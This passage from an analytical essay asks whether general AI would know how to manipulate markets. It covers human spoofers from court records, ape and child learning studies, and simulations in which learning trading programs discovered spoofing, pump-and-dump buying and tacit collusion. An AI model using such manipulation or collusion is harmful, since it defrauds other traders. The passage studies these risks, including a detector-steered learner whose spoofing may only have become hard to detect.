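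Pinker's point about the pace of events also applies more to some schemes than to others. A pump and dump can take days or weeks, so a learner gets few attempts. At Coscia's pace of six tenths of a second per cycle, a spoofer could fit 39,000 cycles into a US trading day of 23,400 seconds, and a simulated market can run even faster. In practice, money and the attention of the exchange limit how many attempts a spoofer gets.

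There has been one formal attempt to derive a trading-related skill from general sophistication. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with, three pennies poorer. Some AI researchers argue that a sophisticated AI won't be open to trades that guarantee a loss, and so will behave as if it were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values each outcome. Bales finds that the argument fails as it stands. It needs four conditions on preferences, and nobody has shown that violating one of them, continuity, leads to a guaranteed loss. Even if the argument worked, an AI that avoided guaranteed losses would have little protection against manipulators. The fund that fell for the spoof had consistent preferences but a wrong estimate of the price. Nor would such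 an AI necessarily know how to inflict losses on others.

### Which claims the arguments support

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that a general learner could acquire the skill of market manipulation, because humans are general learners and some have acquired it. But it is also evidence against the claim that general intelligence brings the skill with it from the start, because every adult has general intelligence and hardly any could run a spoofing scheme without first learning how.

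The argument from shared work gives some support to the claim that a general AI could quickly learn to manipulate the stock market. The support is strongest for an AI that already trades well and weak for one that has only done engineering. Bostrom's argument supports quick learning only if the AI is very good at AI research and can get realistic data about traders. Without the data, it supports only the claim that the AI could learn the skill eventually.

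Pinker's argument about gadgets gives a reason to think that an AI would have to learn the skill and that learning it would take time. It doesn't rule out the AI learning the skill eventually, since Pinker thinks minds acquire gadgets all the time. The same is true of LeCun's point about efficiency, while Hassabis's reply concerns only what is possible with enough time, memory and data. Patel's argument is about how much harm a skilled AI could do, not whether it would have the skill. Chollet's formula doesn't support any of the claims on its own, but it implies that anyone who says an AI would learn "quickly" should report how much the system started with and how much practice it needed.

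None of these arguments is a reason to think that an AI would know how to manipulate the stock market just because it is general, before it had encountered markets or descriptions of them. On the bundle view, a new AI could have this skill, but only if its developers had put it there, by design or through training. In a language model, the skill most likely comes from the training text.

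## What people inherit, copy and discover for themselves

Humans are the only general learners that anyone has studied at length, and some of them learn to manipulate markets. If people acquire specialised skills mainly by being clever, a sufficiently clever machine might do the same. It would have a much harder time if people learn these skills mainly from parents, teachers and colleagues, and it had nobody to copy. Evolution also contributes, and most adult skills draw on all three sources. Psychologists try to separate them by comparing other apes with children too young to have gone to school.

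### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia and had grown up around people. Ten tasks tested skills for dealing with the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, and the other six required learning from, communicating with or understanding someone else. If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have led by about the same margin on both kinds of task, but the percentages of correct responses show that they didn't.

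| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Judging which of two quantities is larger | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
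| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were far better at using the stick. The largest gap was in social learning, where an experimenter showed them how to solve a simple but not obvious problem. The children could usually solve it afterwards, and the apes hardly ever could. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved a specialised ability to learn from other people, which children later use to learn everything else, including mathematics.

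They also mention a result that fits this conclusion less well. The children beat the apes on the physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause before acting, such as telling from a noise where a reward was. Humans may therefore be specialized in understanding hidden causes in general, and other people's intentions may be just one example.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children matched animals with about four times their experience. The tests measured ability rather than speed of learning, so the children could still have been much faster learners.

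It's also unclear how well the tasks detect general intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons. These monkeys have much smaller brains than apes, but to the researchers' surprise, their results were largely comparable. Either a bigger brain helps less than people assume, or these tasks miss much of what it helps with.

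### Stranded explorers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe most of their skills to copying. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) supports this by comparing stranded explorers with the local people. In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, took two ships to look for the North West Passage, with a hand-picked crew and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in northern Canada. When food ran short, the men set off on foot, and all of them died.

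The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

Franklin's men had no less natural intelligence than the Netsilik, and about two years to use it. But they also needed a great deal of knowledge. An Inuit seal hunter, for example, found a breathing hole in the ice under the snow and smelled it to check that a seal still used it. He felt out the shape of the hole with a curved piece of antler, covered most of the opening, and tethered a bit of down over the rest. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

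People can also lose skills that they can't reinvent. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors stopped making kayaks, bows and fishing spears. They remembered these things and would have benefited from them, but went without for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them the skills again.

These cases are good evidence that clever people often fail to discover what others could have taught them, but weaker evidence about what intelligence can discover under better conditions. Franklin's men were short of food, sick with scurvy and possibly poisoned by lead from their tins, so they were poorly placed to spend a season experimenting with harpoons.

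People also had to invent the seal hunt, even if it took many of them several centuries. Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides think humans evolved an ability to improvise by reasoning about cause and effect, and that copying then spreads the results with little effort. Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but they don't think this is enough to explain human success.

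In their own mathematical models, too, some people must discover things. Suppose a good technique is worth 10 to a hunter, but he loses 3 in time and failed attempts working it out, so he gains 7. A copier avoids that loss and gains 10 if the technique still works, or nothing if conditions have changed. Copying brings a larger gain at first, so it spreads. But as more people copy other copiers, more of the techniques in use are out of date. Once only 70 per cent of them still work, copiers also gain 7 on average, and everyone is as well off as if nobody had copied. Copying makes the population better off only if it also helps people find new techniques, for instance because they copy when a problem is hard and experiment when it is easy, or because they improve on what they copied.

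Many inventions mix copying and discovery. In 1824 a West Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he stopped paddling to aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, which didn't help, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder, which didn't help much either. Younger hunters copied him, but their plates were so crude that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates steadied the kayaks, and over the next 50 years hunters refined them into a proper keel.

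*Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI that draws on Henrich, goes much further and puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". This is hard to reconcile with the results on social learning. The apes saw the same demonstrations as the children and learned almost nothing from them, so copying well must take considerable ability.

### How far one skill helps with another

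People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and at spotting patterns in shapes. Statisticians summarise these correlations with a single number called the *g factor*, which typically accounts for a little under half of the differences between people on a broad set of tests. Researchers have found similar correlations in several other species.

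The g factor describes differences between people, and it doesn't follow that learning one thing makes a person better at another. Tall people tend to have big feet, but stretching someone's feet won't make her taller. Suppose trading skill has a correlation of 0.5 with g among people with the same training as traders. Someone two standard deviations above average in g, roughly the top 2 per cent, should then be about one standard deviation above average at trading, or better than about 84 per cent of her classmates. This advantage appears only after they have all had the training, because none of them can trade before it.

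Experiments on whether skills carry over from one field to another have mostly been disappointing. Children who take chess lessons sometimes do better at mathematics than classmates who get nothing extra. But when the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled studies of training in chess, music and memory, they found that the gains were smaller in better-designed experiments, and small or absent when the comparison group did some other new activity.

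Even within chess, skill is narrow. After looking for five seconds at a position from a real game, a master can put most of the pieces back from memory, but if the pieces are scattered at random he does little better than a beginner. He has learned the patterns that occur in real games, and his memory in general is unremarkable.

Reading is an important exception because it helps with almost everything, but mainly by making it easier to learn from others. A physicist who decided to take up spoofing would get much more help from being able to read a court judgment about it than from her knowledge of physics.

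### Where spoofers learned to spoof

Most intelligent people can't manipulate a market, but court records contain a fair amount of evidence about how some people learned to.

Spoofing is older than the electronic order book. It was "once a valued skill in face-to-face trading" (MacKenzie, 2022, *Spoofing*), when traders stood in a crowded pit and shouted their bids and offers. Most financial markets moved to electronic platforms in the 2000s, which let traders automate their orders and made new, much faster kinds of manipulation possible (Verhulst, 2024, *Market Manipulation in a High-Frequency Context*). Orders on the big American futures exchanges also became anonymous. (A *future* is a contract to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now.) Traders who bluff on a screen therefore have much less to fear from the people they fool than pit traders, who presumably had to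 worry about their reputations.

By 2011, high-frequency trading programs accounted for about 65 per cent of activity in commodity futures, according to Kim, McGill and colleagues (2018) in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*. Congress made spoofing a crime in 2010.

Michael Coscia was the first person the US government prosecuted under the new law. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeal court's opinion, says he told regulators that he had watched his screen for "years or weeks" and noticed that more trading tended to happen when the orders on one side were larger than those on the other. He then hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, who testified that Coscia asked for programs that would act like a decoy and help to "pump" the market. Over about ten weeks in 2011, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made him $1.4 million. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced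 him to three years in prison.

Coscia's case is the closest of these to a discovery. By his account, he noticed a regularity in the order book and built a machine to exploit it, without anyone teaching him. But he had a good reason to say so, because his defence was that his orders were genuine, and saying he had learned the trick from other spoofers would have meant admitting to spoofing. Some of the lopsided markets he saw may also have been other people's spoofs, in which case he was copying them without knowing it.

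Kim and colleagues, who were Coscia's lawyers, argued that futures traders had no shared idea of what "spoofing" meant, but at least one trader was using the word two years before Coscia's programs started. In February 2009 Navinder Sarao, who traded contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, emailed a programmer that when he was "short", and so stood to gain from a fall in the price, he wanted to "spoof it" down. The U.S. Department of Justice included the email in its indictment, *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015), and he later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

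Sarao already knew the trick by then, but he couldn't yet make money from it. His false orders kept getting filled, and at the end of February he complained that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time" and losing a lot of money. He asked for features that would keep his orders at the back of the queue and cancel them if the price came close. In May the cancelling function still didn't work properly, and he was losing money. He turned to the company that made his trading software, and by mid-July he told them their formula had been a good help. In November he asked for the code so he could play around with new versions.

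A gifted professional trader, with paid programmers, took nearly six months to get from the idea to a tool he was happy with. He had also spent years learning to trade. According to Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Culprit Seen as Childlike Gamer Not Fit for Prison*, he started at a trading arcade above a supermarket, which he joined after answering a newspaper advertisement.

The indictment doesn't mention where Sarao got the idea, but other evidence suggests that he got it from watching the market. In the same Bloomberg report, an autism expert consulted by his lawyers says Sarao was following the rules he saw other traders using, including spoofing. That explanation helps his defence, but Business Insider's *The trader blamed for the 'flash crash' tried to blow the whistle* adds that he had complained to the Chicago exchange about other traders more than 100 times, often saying when the supposed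 violations took place. He was evidently studying other people's orders closely. His case looks rather like the kayak keel, in that the idea was already around but took a lot of expensive tinkering to make it work.

Traders at big banks who spoofed usually learned it from colleagues. Christian Trunz, a precious metals trader at JPMorgan, "learned to spoof from more senior traders", according to the Justice Department, quoted in Investment Executive. John Edmonds told a jury he had learned it at the same bank (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). David Liew, of Deutsche Bank, practised alongside his colleagues until he could recognise their spoofs on sight, according to BloombergQuint's *Deutsche Bank Spoofer Tells Jury His Bosses Showed Him How*.

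Harnaik Lakhan, a trader at Merrill's London office, may have learned to spoof without being taught. In BloombergQuint's *Ex Merrill Trader Says He Learned to Spoof From Pacilio Bases*, he describes watching two colleagues' orders on the bank's internal system and then using the same techniques himself. Trunz and Edmonds had pleaded guilty and Lakhan was cooperating to avoid prosecution, so all three had a motive to spread the blame, but they gave similar accounts of different banks.

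These cases probably over-represent copying, because prosecutors find it easier to build a case at a bank, where colleagues can testify, than against someone who worked out a trick alone and told nobody. Lawyers on both sides also mostly have no reason to ask where a trader got the idea, since the court has to establish what he intended and the source hardly affects the verdict. None of these cases identifies the first person to spoof an electronic order book, who may have carried the habit over from the trading pit.

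The human evidence includes people who copied spoofing at work, apparently without much difficulty, and one who needed months to perfect it. All of them were already traders when they learned it. The evidence includes no clear case of someone inventing spoofing with no example to follow.

### How an AI differs from a person

An AI doesn't inherit a toddler's social abilities. A child of two and a half can already work out what a stranger is trying to do, but an AI can do so only if its designers or its training have supplied a similar ability. Lacking this ability could be a serious handicap in a pump and dump that relies on false news. It matters less for spoofing, because many of the targets are programs. Park took Coscia's instructions to mean that he wanted a reaction from other algorithms, and a learner can observe that reaction as a movement in prices without knowing what a human trader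 is thinking.

People also have only one lifetime in which to learn, and their skills partly die with them. An AI company can run many copies of a system at once and give all of them whatever one copy has learned, so skills needn't be lost the way the Polar Inuit lost the kayak. A language model is also trained on more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. Sarao had to wait weeks for each new version of his program, while an AI that writes its own code might need only minutes. His six months are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI would take, which may be far less.

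*Limits to Learning* argues that a shortage of data will slow machines down just as it slows people down. Its main example is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself and within days surpassed what humans had learned over centuries. This was possible because every game it played was a real game of Go, but most of the world can't be simulated so faithfully. A stock exchange can be simulated only in part, since a programmer can reproduce its rules for matching orders exactly but not the behaviour of its traders.

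## Trading programs that discover spoofing by trial and error

Court cases can't show whether a trader could discover spoofing alone, because every trader in them had spent a long time watching other traders. Researchers can run a better test on a program, because they know all the data it has received. If a program that has never received an example or description of a spoof order starts spoofing because it is profitable, imitation isn't the only way to learn it.

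### Learning without human examples

Board games provide the best-known evidence that a program can learn without human examples. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started with only the rules and played random moves at first. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in the same way.

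Developers later applied reinforcement learning to language models, rewarding them for correct answers to math and programming problems. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI should go much further. They wrote that high-quality human data is running out in important fields and can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. They want AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. A brokerage account provides this kind of reward because its balance rises or falls regardless of anyone's opinion of the trades.

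### Q-learning

*Q-learning* is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each situation *s* and each action *a* it could take there. The number estimates how much reward the program will collect in total if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After every action, the program corrects the estimate:

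new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [ *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − old *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward the program just received, *s*′ is its new situation, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest number in the table for any action in that situation. As before, γ makes later rewards count a little less. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the program moves its old estimate towards the new evidence.

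Suppose a program owns some shares that it can't yet sell at a profit. It places a large bid just below the current price, which earns nothing and costs $1 in fees, so *r* = −1. The price then rises, and the table gives a value of $200 to selling in this new situation. If the old estimate for placing the bid was 10, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the new estimate is

10 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.99 × 200 − 10) = 10 + 0.1 × 187 = 28.7

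Although the bid lost a dollar, its value nearly tripled because it led to a situation in which the program could make money. The higher value can later pass back to the step before, such as buying the shares. Q-learning can therefore find tricks whose early steps lose money, if the program has stumbled on the profitable ending at least once. The table only has a higher number than before for placing a bid at a certain moment, and nothing in it refers to deceiving anybody.

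To discover new strategies, a program has to sometimes try actions that don't look best. One common rule chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its *Q*. If three actions have *Q* values of 2, 1 and 0, the program picks them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. If the values were raw dollar amounts, a $10 gap would make the better action about 22,000 times as likely as the other, and the program would almost stop experimenting after its first lucky trade.

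### An accidental spoofer

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, investigated whether an honest developer could build a spoofing program by accident. He used a simulated stock exchange with about a thousand traders. Five hundred bid more or less at random around a private valuation, and another 500 compared the market price with their own estimate of the stock's value. The other ten were fast programs that read the order book to predict short-term price moves, and they were the only traders that a false order could fool directly.

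Byrd first checked that spoofing was possible in this market by writing a spoofer by hand and running 1,160 simulated trading days. The spoofer made money at the expense of the order-book readers. He then trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from sequences of 20 consecutive orders and cancellations. The network scores each sequence from 0 to 1. Because its examples of spoofing all came from the hand-written spoofer, a high score means that a program behaves like that spoofer.

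Next he replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning program. It described its situation by answering seven yes-or-no questions:

- Does it own shares?
- Did it buy them at a good price?
- Could it buy now for less than a reasonable price?
- Could it sell now for its target profit?
- Would selling now lose more than its permitted maximum?
- Does it have unfilled orders?
- Has the market moved since it placed them?

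It could take six actions: buy a fixed number of shares immediately, place a bid slightly below the current price, sell everything it owned, cancel its unfilled orders, replace an old bid with one closer to the current price, or do nothing. Seven yes-or-no answers give at most 128 situations, so everything the program could learn fits into a table of 768 numbers. Its reward was the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Each program trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd then measured its profit over ten more. He repeated the process ten times.

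| Trader | Average daily profit | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | $517 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learner that can only buy, sell or do nothing | $405 | 0.000 |
| Learner with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| All six actions, with profits from spoofing discounted | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| All six actions, with spoofing-like actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 |

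The learner with three actions found a modest, honest way to make money. The learner with all six actions made about 150 times as much, mostly from the order-book readers, and its behaviour closely resembled spoofing. Byrd never showed it a spoofer's orders or the detector's score. It began with a slight bias towards doing nothing, so it clearly didn't have the skill at the start, and acquired it in ten simulated days.

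The three-action learner could neither cancel orders nor place a bid that waited in the book, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cancelling. A program that could place bids but never withdraw them might still mislead traders who read the book, though it would have to buy whatever other traders sold to it.

The $61,764 in the table is the profit for false bids of 2,500 shares, while the score of 0.755 is an average over all the sizes that Byrd tried. Profit depended heavily on size:

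| Shares in each bid | Learner's average daily profit | Average daily loss of each slower order-book reader |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | $23,644 | $118,565 |
| 1,000 | $100,450 | $293,520 |
| 1,250 | $119,480 | $499,619 |
| 1,500 | $120,997 | $546,697 |
| 2,000 | $96,195 | $614,292 |
| 2,500 | $61,764 | $756,587 |

Small bids didn't influence the readers enough to move the price much. When bids exceeded 1,500 shares, the readers' losses kept growing, but the learner's profit fell. Byrd doesn't explain the fall, though he reports that the learner had rare, catastrophic losses, probably when another trader filled its false bids. A larger bid would increase each of those losses.

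With bids of 2,500 shares, the ten readers together lost about $7 million a day, and the spoofer collected less than 1 per cent of it. The rest went to the thousand random and value traders, much as the innocent sellers at $10.04 and $10.05 gained from the spoofing in the earlier example.

The victims were also unrealistic, because the nine slower readers each lost three quarters of a million dollars a day and kept reading the order book in the same way. A real trading firm would have switched its program off, probably on the first morning, and some of the traders in Wang and colleagues' simulated market stopped reading the book. Byrd's study therefore shows that a learning program can discover spoofing when its victims never adapt, but his profit figures are a poor estimate of what it could earn on a real exchange.

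### Steering the learner away from spoofing

Byrd then tried to remove the spoofing while keeping all six actions. In one version he discounted the profit on a sale according to the detector's score for the program's last 20 actions, so a $1,000 profit that followed a sequence with a score of 0.9 counted as only $100. In the other he left the reward unchanged, but before each choice the detector scored the program's recent history with each possible action added, and the program became less likely to choose the actions that looked like spoofing.

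Both versions made about a third of the unrestricted learner's profit, but still roughly 40 to 50 times what the honest programs made. They also avoided the unrestricted learner's catastrophic losses. Byrd concludes that both versions learned to trade profitably without spoofing.

However, each of the slower order-book readers still lost about $85,000 a day, compared with less than $2,000 when the learner had only three actions. A low average score could mean that the steered programs still spoofed a small part of the time, or that they found a way to mislead the readers that doesn't look like the hand-written spoofer. Byrd accepts that this kind of guidance can only suppress behaviour that the detector recognises.

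### Moving the price by buying

An earlier study, Mizuta's *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), produced manipulation with even simpler actions. It used a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of candidate solutions by a process like natural selection. Each candidate was a list of 800 instructions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm tested each of 10,000 candidates in a simulated market, kept the 400 that earned the most, and replaced the rest with spliced and randomly altered lists. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, which took 15 million simulations.

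The market contained 900 other traders, who forecast the price from the gap between the price and the stock's underlying value, the recent trend, and random noise. Following the winning list, the program bought heavily early in the session, which pushed the price up. Trend-following traders kept pushing it up after the program slowed its buying, and the program then sold its shares at the higher price. This is a pump and dump that uses orders instead of rumours. The program couldn't have spoofed, because it had no waiting orders to cancel.

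There are about 10³⁸² possible lists of 800 instructions, so the algorithm can't have found a good one by trying them all. It probably succeeded because a crude version of the trick already earns something, and selection can then improve it a little at a time.

Mizuta also ran the algorithm on prices that didn't react to its trades. Developers often test trading programs this way by replaying historical prices, which is called *backtesting*. In this test, the algorithm bought shares when they were cheap relative to their underlying value. It couldn't discover manipulation because nothing it did could move a price. A developer who trains a program only on past prices is therefore unlikely to produce this kind of manipulator by accident, but one who uses a realistic simulation or a live exchange might.

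Mizuta's result is weaker evidence of a skill than Byrd's. Every simulation used the same random numbers, so the other traders would have behaved identically each time if the program had done nothing. The winning list was a timetable for that one session and couldn't respond to a different one. Mizuta also ran the whole search only once. He considers that enough to show that such a discovery is possible, but leaves open how easily it happens.

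### When spoofing is the best strategy

Byrd and Mizuta each studied particular programs. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas instead worked out mathematically the conditions under which spoofing is the best strategy for a *market maker*, a dealer who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the gap between the two prices. Under those conditions, any learning program that finds the best strategy in their model will spoof, whichever learning method it uses.

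Spoofing can be profitable because other traders react to the order book. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, an offer to sell Apple shares at the best price had a 12.9 per cent chance of finding a buyer within a second when the book was balanced, and a 19.1 per cent chance when buy orders heavily outweighed sell orders. A market maker who wants to sell can therefore gain by placing a large false bid first.

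Somebody may fill the large bid and leave her with even more shares. At each step, the model penalizes her by a constant *c* times the square of the number of units she holds. If she holds two units, the penalty is 4*c*. If her false bid then attracts a seller, she holds three and the penalty is 9*c*. When *c* is large, she would rather sell immediately at the best bid and give up the gap between the prices. When *c* is smaller, she is more willing to take the risk, and Cartea and colleagues find that programs for market makers who are more tolerant of holding shares spoof more often. In every stock they examined, the best strategy included spoofing for some range of tolerance.

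*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) proves that the manipulation disappears as the gap between the best bid and the best ask shrinks to zero. With no gap, a market maker can sell immediately at the same price she would get by waiting, so she has no reason to trick anyone into buying. The paper also reports that two learning market makers can come to coordinate their manipulation.

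García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, adds that the market maker sometimes benefits when somebody fills her large bid, because she can quickly sell what she bought while the book still looks full of buyers. He calls this spoofing only when she would prefer the large order to go unfilled, and treats the other cases as a different kind of manipulation.

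A proof that a strategy is best predicts what a program will do only if the program learns well enough to find that strategy. The proofs don't show how long the learning takes, or what a program does if it ends up with a worse strategy. Byrd's learner provides some evidence that an ordinary learning method can find such a strategy, although in a different simulated market.

### How much the designers supplied

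None of these programs copied a human manipulator, but people who knew about manipulation designed all the experiments. A designer can build much of a trick into a program without showing it any examples, by choosing the actions it can take, its reward and the traders it meets.

In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard gave their program the most help. They represented an investor's progress as moves on a small grid, with an obstacle standing for a shortage of willing sellers. The program could choose honest moves or manipulative ones that shifted the obstacle out of the way. From one square, an investor needed four honest moves to reach the goal but only two manipulative ones. The program also had complete knowledge of how the grid worked, so it didn't have to experiment. Spoofing was among the best moves in most squares, and in none once they added a large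 enough fine. The study is useful evidence about the incentives to spoof, but not about whether a program would discover spoofing, because this one only had to choose it from the moves it was given.

One action available to the trading program is to place a large order that disappears before the next step. That is most of a spoof, although Cartea and colleagues did not include manipulation as an action and García Arenas describes the individual actions as innocuous. In the model, other traders can fill at most one unit of the large order. This removes most of the risk faced by the spoofer in the earlier example, who could have ended up with 20,000 unwanted shares.

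Byrd's program had to put together more of the trick itself. Byrd meant the waiting bid as a patient way to buy shares, but the program learned to place it when it already owned shares and was better off selling. However, Byrd had checked beforehand that he could write a profitable spoofer using the same seven questions and six actions, and one of those actions, moving an old bid closer to the current price, is just what a spoofer needs. The program's messages also reached the exchange more than 600 times faster than those of the quickest order-book reader.

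The objection about actions has limits, because real exchanges let every trader, including a program, place and cancel orders. Mizuta's program could only buy, sell or wait, and it still found a way to manipulate the price. Removing every action that could be part of a manipulation would leave a program unable to trade.

The seven questions are a more serious problem because they showed Byrd's program which few facts about the market mattered. *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024), a student project that Byrd supervised, reduced this help by replacing the table with a neural network, which can take in a continuous stream of information such as prices. Warlick trained the network for 45 simulated days. It also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel orders, but it often learned to make money without spoofing, perhaps because it could detect other patterns in the market.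 A learner with more ways to make a profit may be less likely to settle on an illegal one.

This makes it hard to accept the broader claim in *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) that spoofing by AI agents "arises often". The claim rests on a handful of studies, most of which were designed to look for manipulation in markets where it was profitable. We can't infer from them how often spoofing would arise among trading programs in general.

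The designers also chose which traders the programs could exploit. Byrd included ten programs that treated the orders in the book as genuine. Mizuta let his traders give the recent trend up to 100 times the maximum weight he allowed for the stock's underlying value, so a program that started a trend could expect others to follow it. He did check that his simulated prices shared two statistical features with nearly all real markets: extreme moves are more common than a bell curve would predict, and volatile periods cluster together. Real markets also contain trend followers and traders who read the order book, and the Nasdaq data show that traders respond to a lopsided book.

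A trader can profit from manipulation without misleading other traders if it holds a contract whose payout depends on a financial benchmark, a published figure that is often an average of recent trades. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a manipulator who gains from moving a benchmark, and uses reinforcement learning to find some of the manipulator's strategies. The other traders in the simulation used simple strategies that didn't involve predicting prices from the order book. The manipulator did worse on its trades but gained much more from the benchmark.

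### From narrow programs to general ones

Byrd's and Mizuta's experiments refute the claim that harmful skills can come only from imitation. They don't show that general intelligence brings such skills, since neither program was a general learner. Byrd's could only trade one stock, and it stored everything it learned in a table of at most 768 numbers. If a program that simple can spoof a simple market, spoofing may not require general intelligence.

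Byrd's program started with seven useful questions chosen for it. A general AI would have to work out for itself that the state of the order book matters, among thousands of other things it could pay attention to. But it could reason about why traders respond to a lopsided book, whereas Byrd's program could only learn that some actions paid better than others.

The program's ten days of training suggest that a learner with a suitable simulation can get through the trial-and-error part of the skill quickly. The ten days can't be compared directly with Sarao's six months, because the program lost no real money and its victims never changed their behaviour.

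A general AI could build that simulation from Byrd's market simulator, which is open source. But it would still have to find out how many traders on a real exchange behave like the ten simulated traders that read the order book.

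## Trading programs that learn to collude and move prices together

Byrd's and Mizuta's programs were the only learners in their markets. On a real exchange, several firms may run learning programs, and the best strategy for each depends on what the others have learned. The programs might compete so hard that none of them earns much. They might instead limit competition with each other, as members of a cartel do, or push a price up together and sell to traders who buy because it is rising.

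Economists have generally doubted that traders could do either of these things without talking to each other. To keep their 10-cent gap without communicating, each dealer in the earlier example would have to guess what the other considers fair, notice when the other cheats, and hope that the other understands the retaliation. Laboratory experiments with people and case studies of cartels suggest that communication matters a lot. Regulators have therefore looked for evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion, as Goldstein explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank.

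Programs may not need to communicate to collude. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) tested Q-learning programs that set prices for competing products in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep profits above the competitive level by answering price cuts with price cuts of their own. Collusion was easy in this market, however, because demand followed a fixed rule, nothing happened at random, and each program could see what its rivals had charged. A speculator on an exchange usually sees only the price, which may have moved because of a rival's trades or because an unrelated trader needed cash.

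### Two traders who know what an asset is worth

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the experiment to a simulated financial market. In each period the market trades a new asset that expires at the end of the period, like a futures contract on its last day. If we take the units to be dollars, its value varies at random around an average of $1, typically by about a dollar. The market has four kinds of participant:

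- Speculators, usually two, who know exactly what the asset will pay. The learning programs play this part.
- Noise traders, who buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
- Contrarian investors, who buy when the price is below $1 and sell when it is above, without trying to find out the true value. They could be pension funds hedging a risk, or private investors who trade on price charts.
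- A market maker, who sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders but not who sent what. It sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and, to a lesser extent, stays close to the asset's value.

In the main version of the market, the contrarian investors sell five more contracts for every cent that the price rises above $1. When the noise traders do nothing, the price therefore settles at almost exactly $1 plus a fifth of a cent for each contract the speculators buy.

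Suppose the asset is worth $2. A speculator wants to buy it at any price below that, but its own purchases push the price up for both speculators. If each buys the amount that is best for itself given what the other buys, they reach the competitive outcome, in which they buy more than a cartel would.

| | Contracts bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 each | $1.67 | $55.56 each |
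| Both follow the cartel | 125 each | $1.50 | $62.50 each |
| One breaks ranks | 167 and 125 | $1.58 | $69.44 and $52.08 |

Each speculator does best by competing while the other holds back, but both do worse if both compete than if both hold back. Dou and colleagues score the programs on a scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means cartel profits. A perfect cartel earns only 12.5 per cent more than competitors do, so the scale covers a fairly narrow range of profits.

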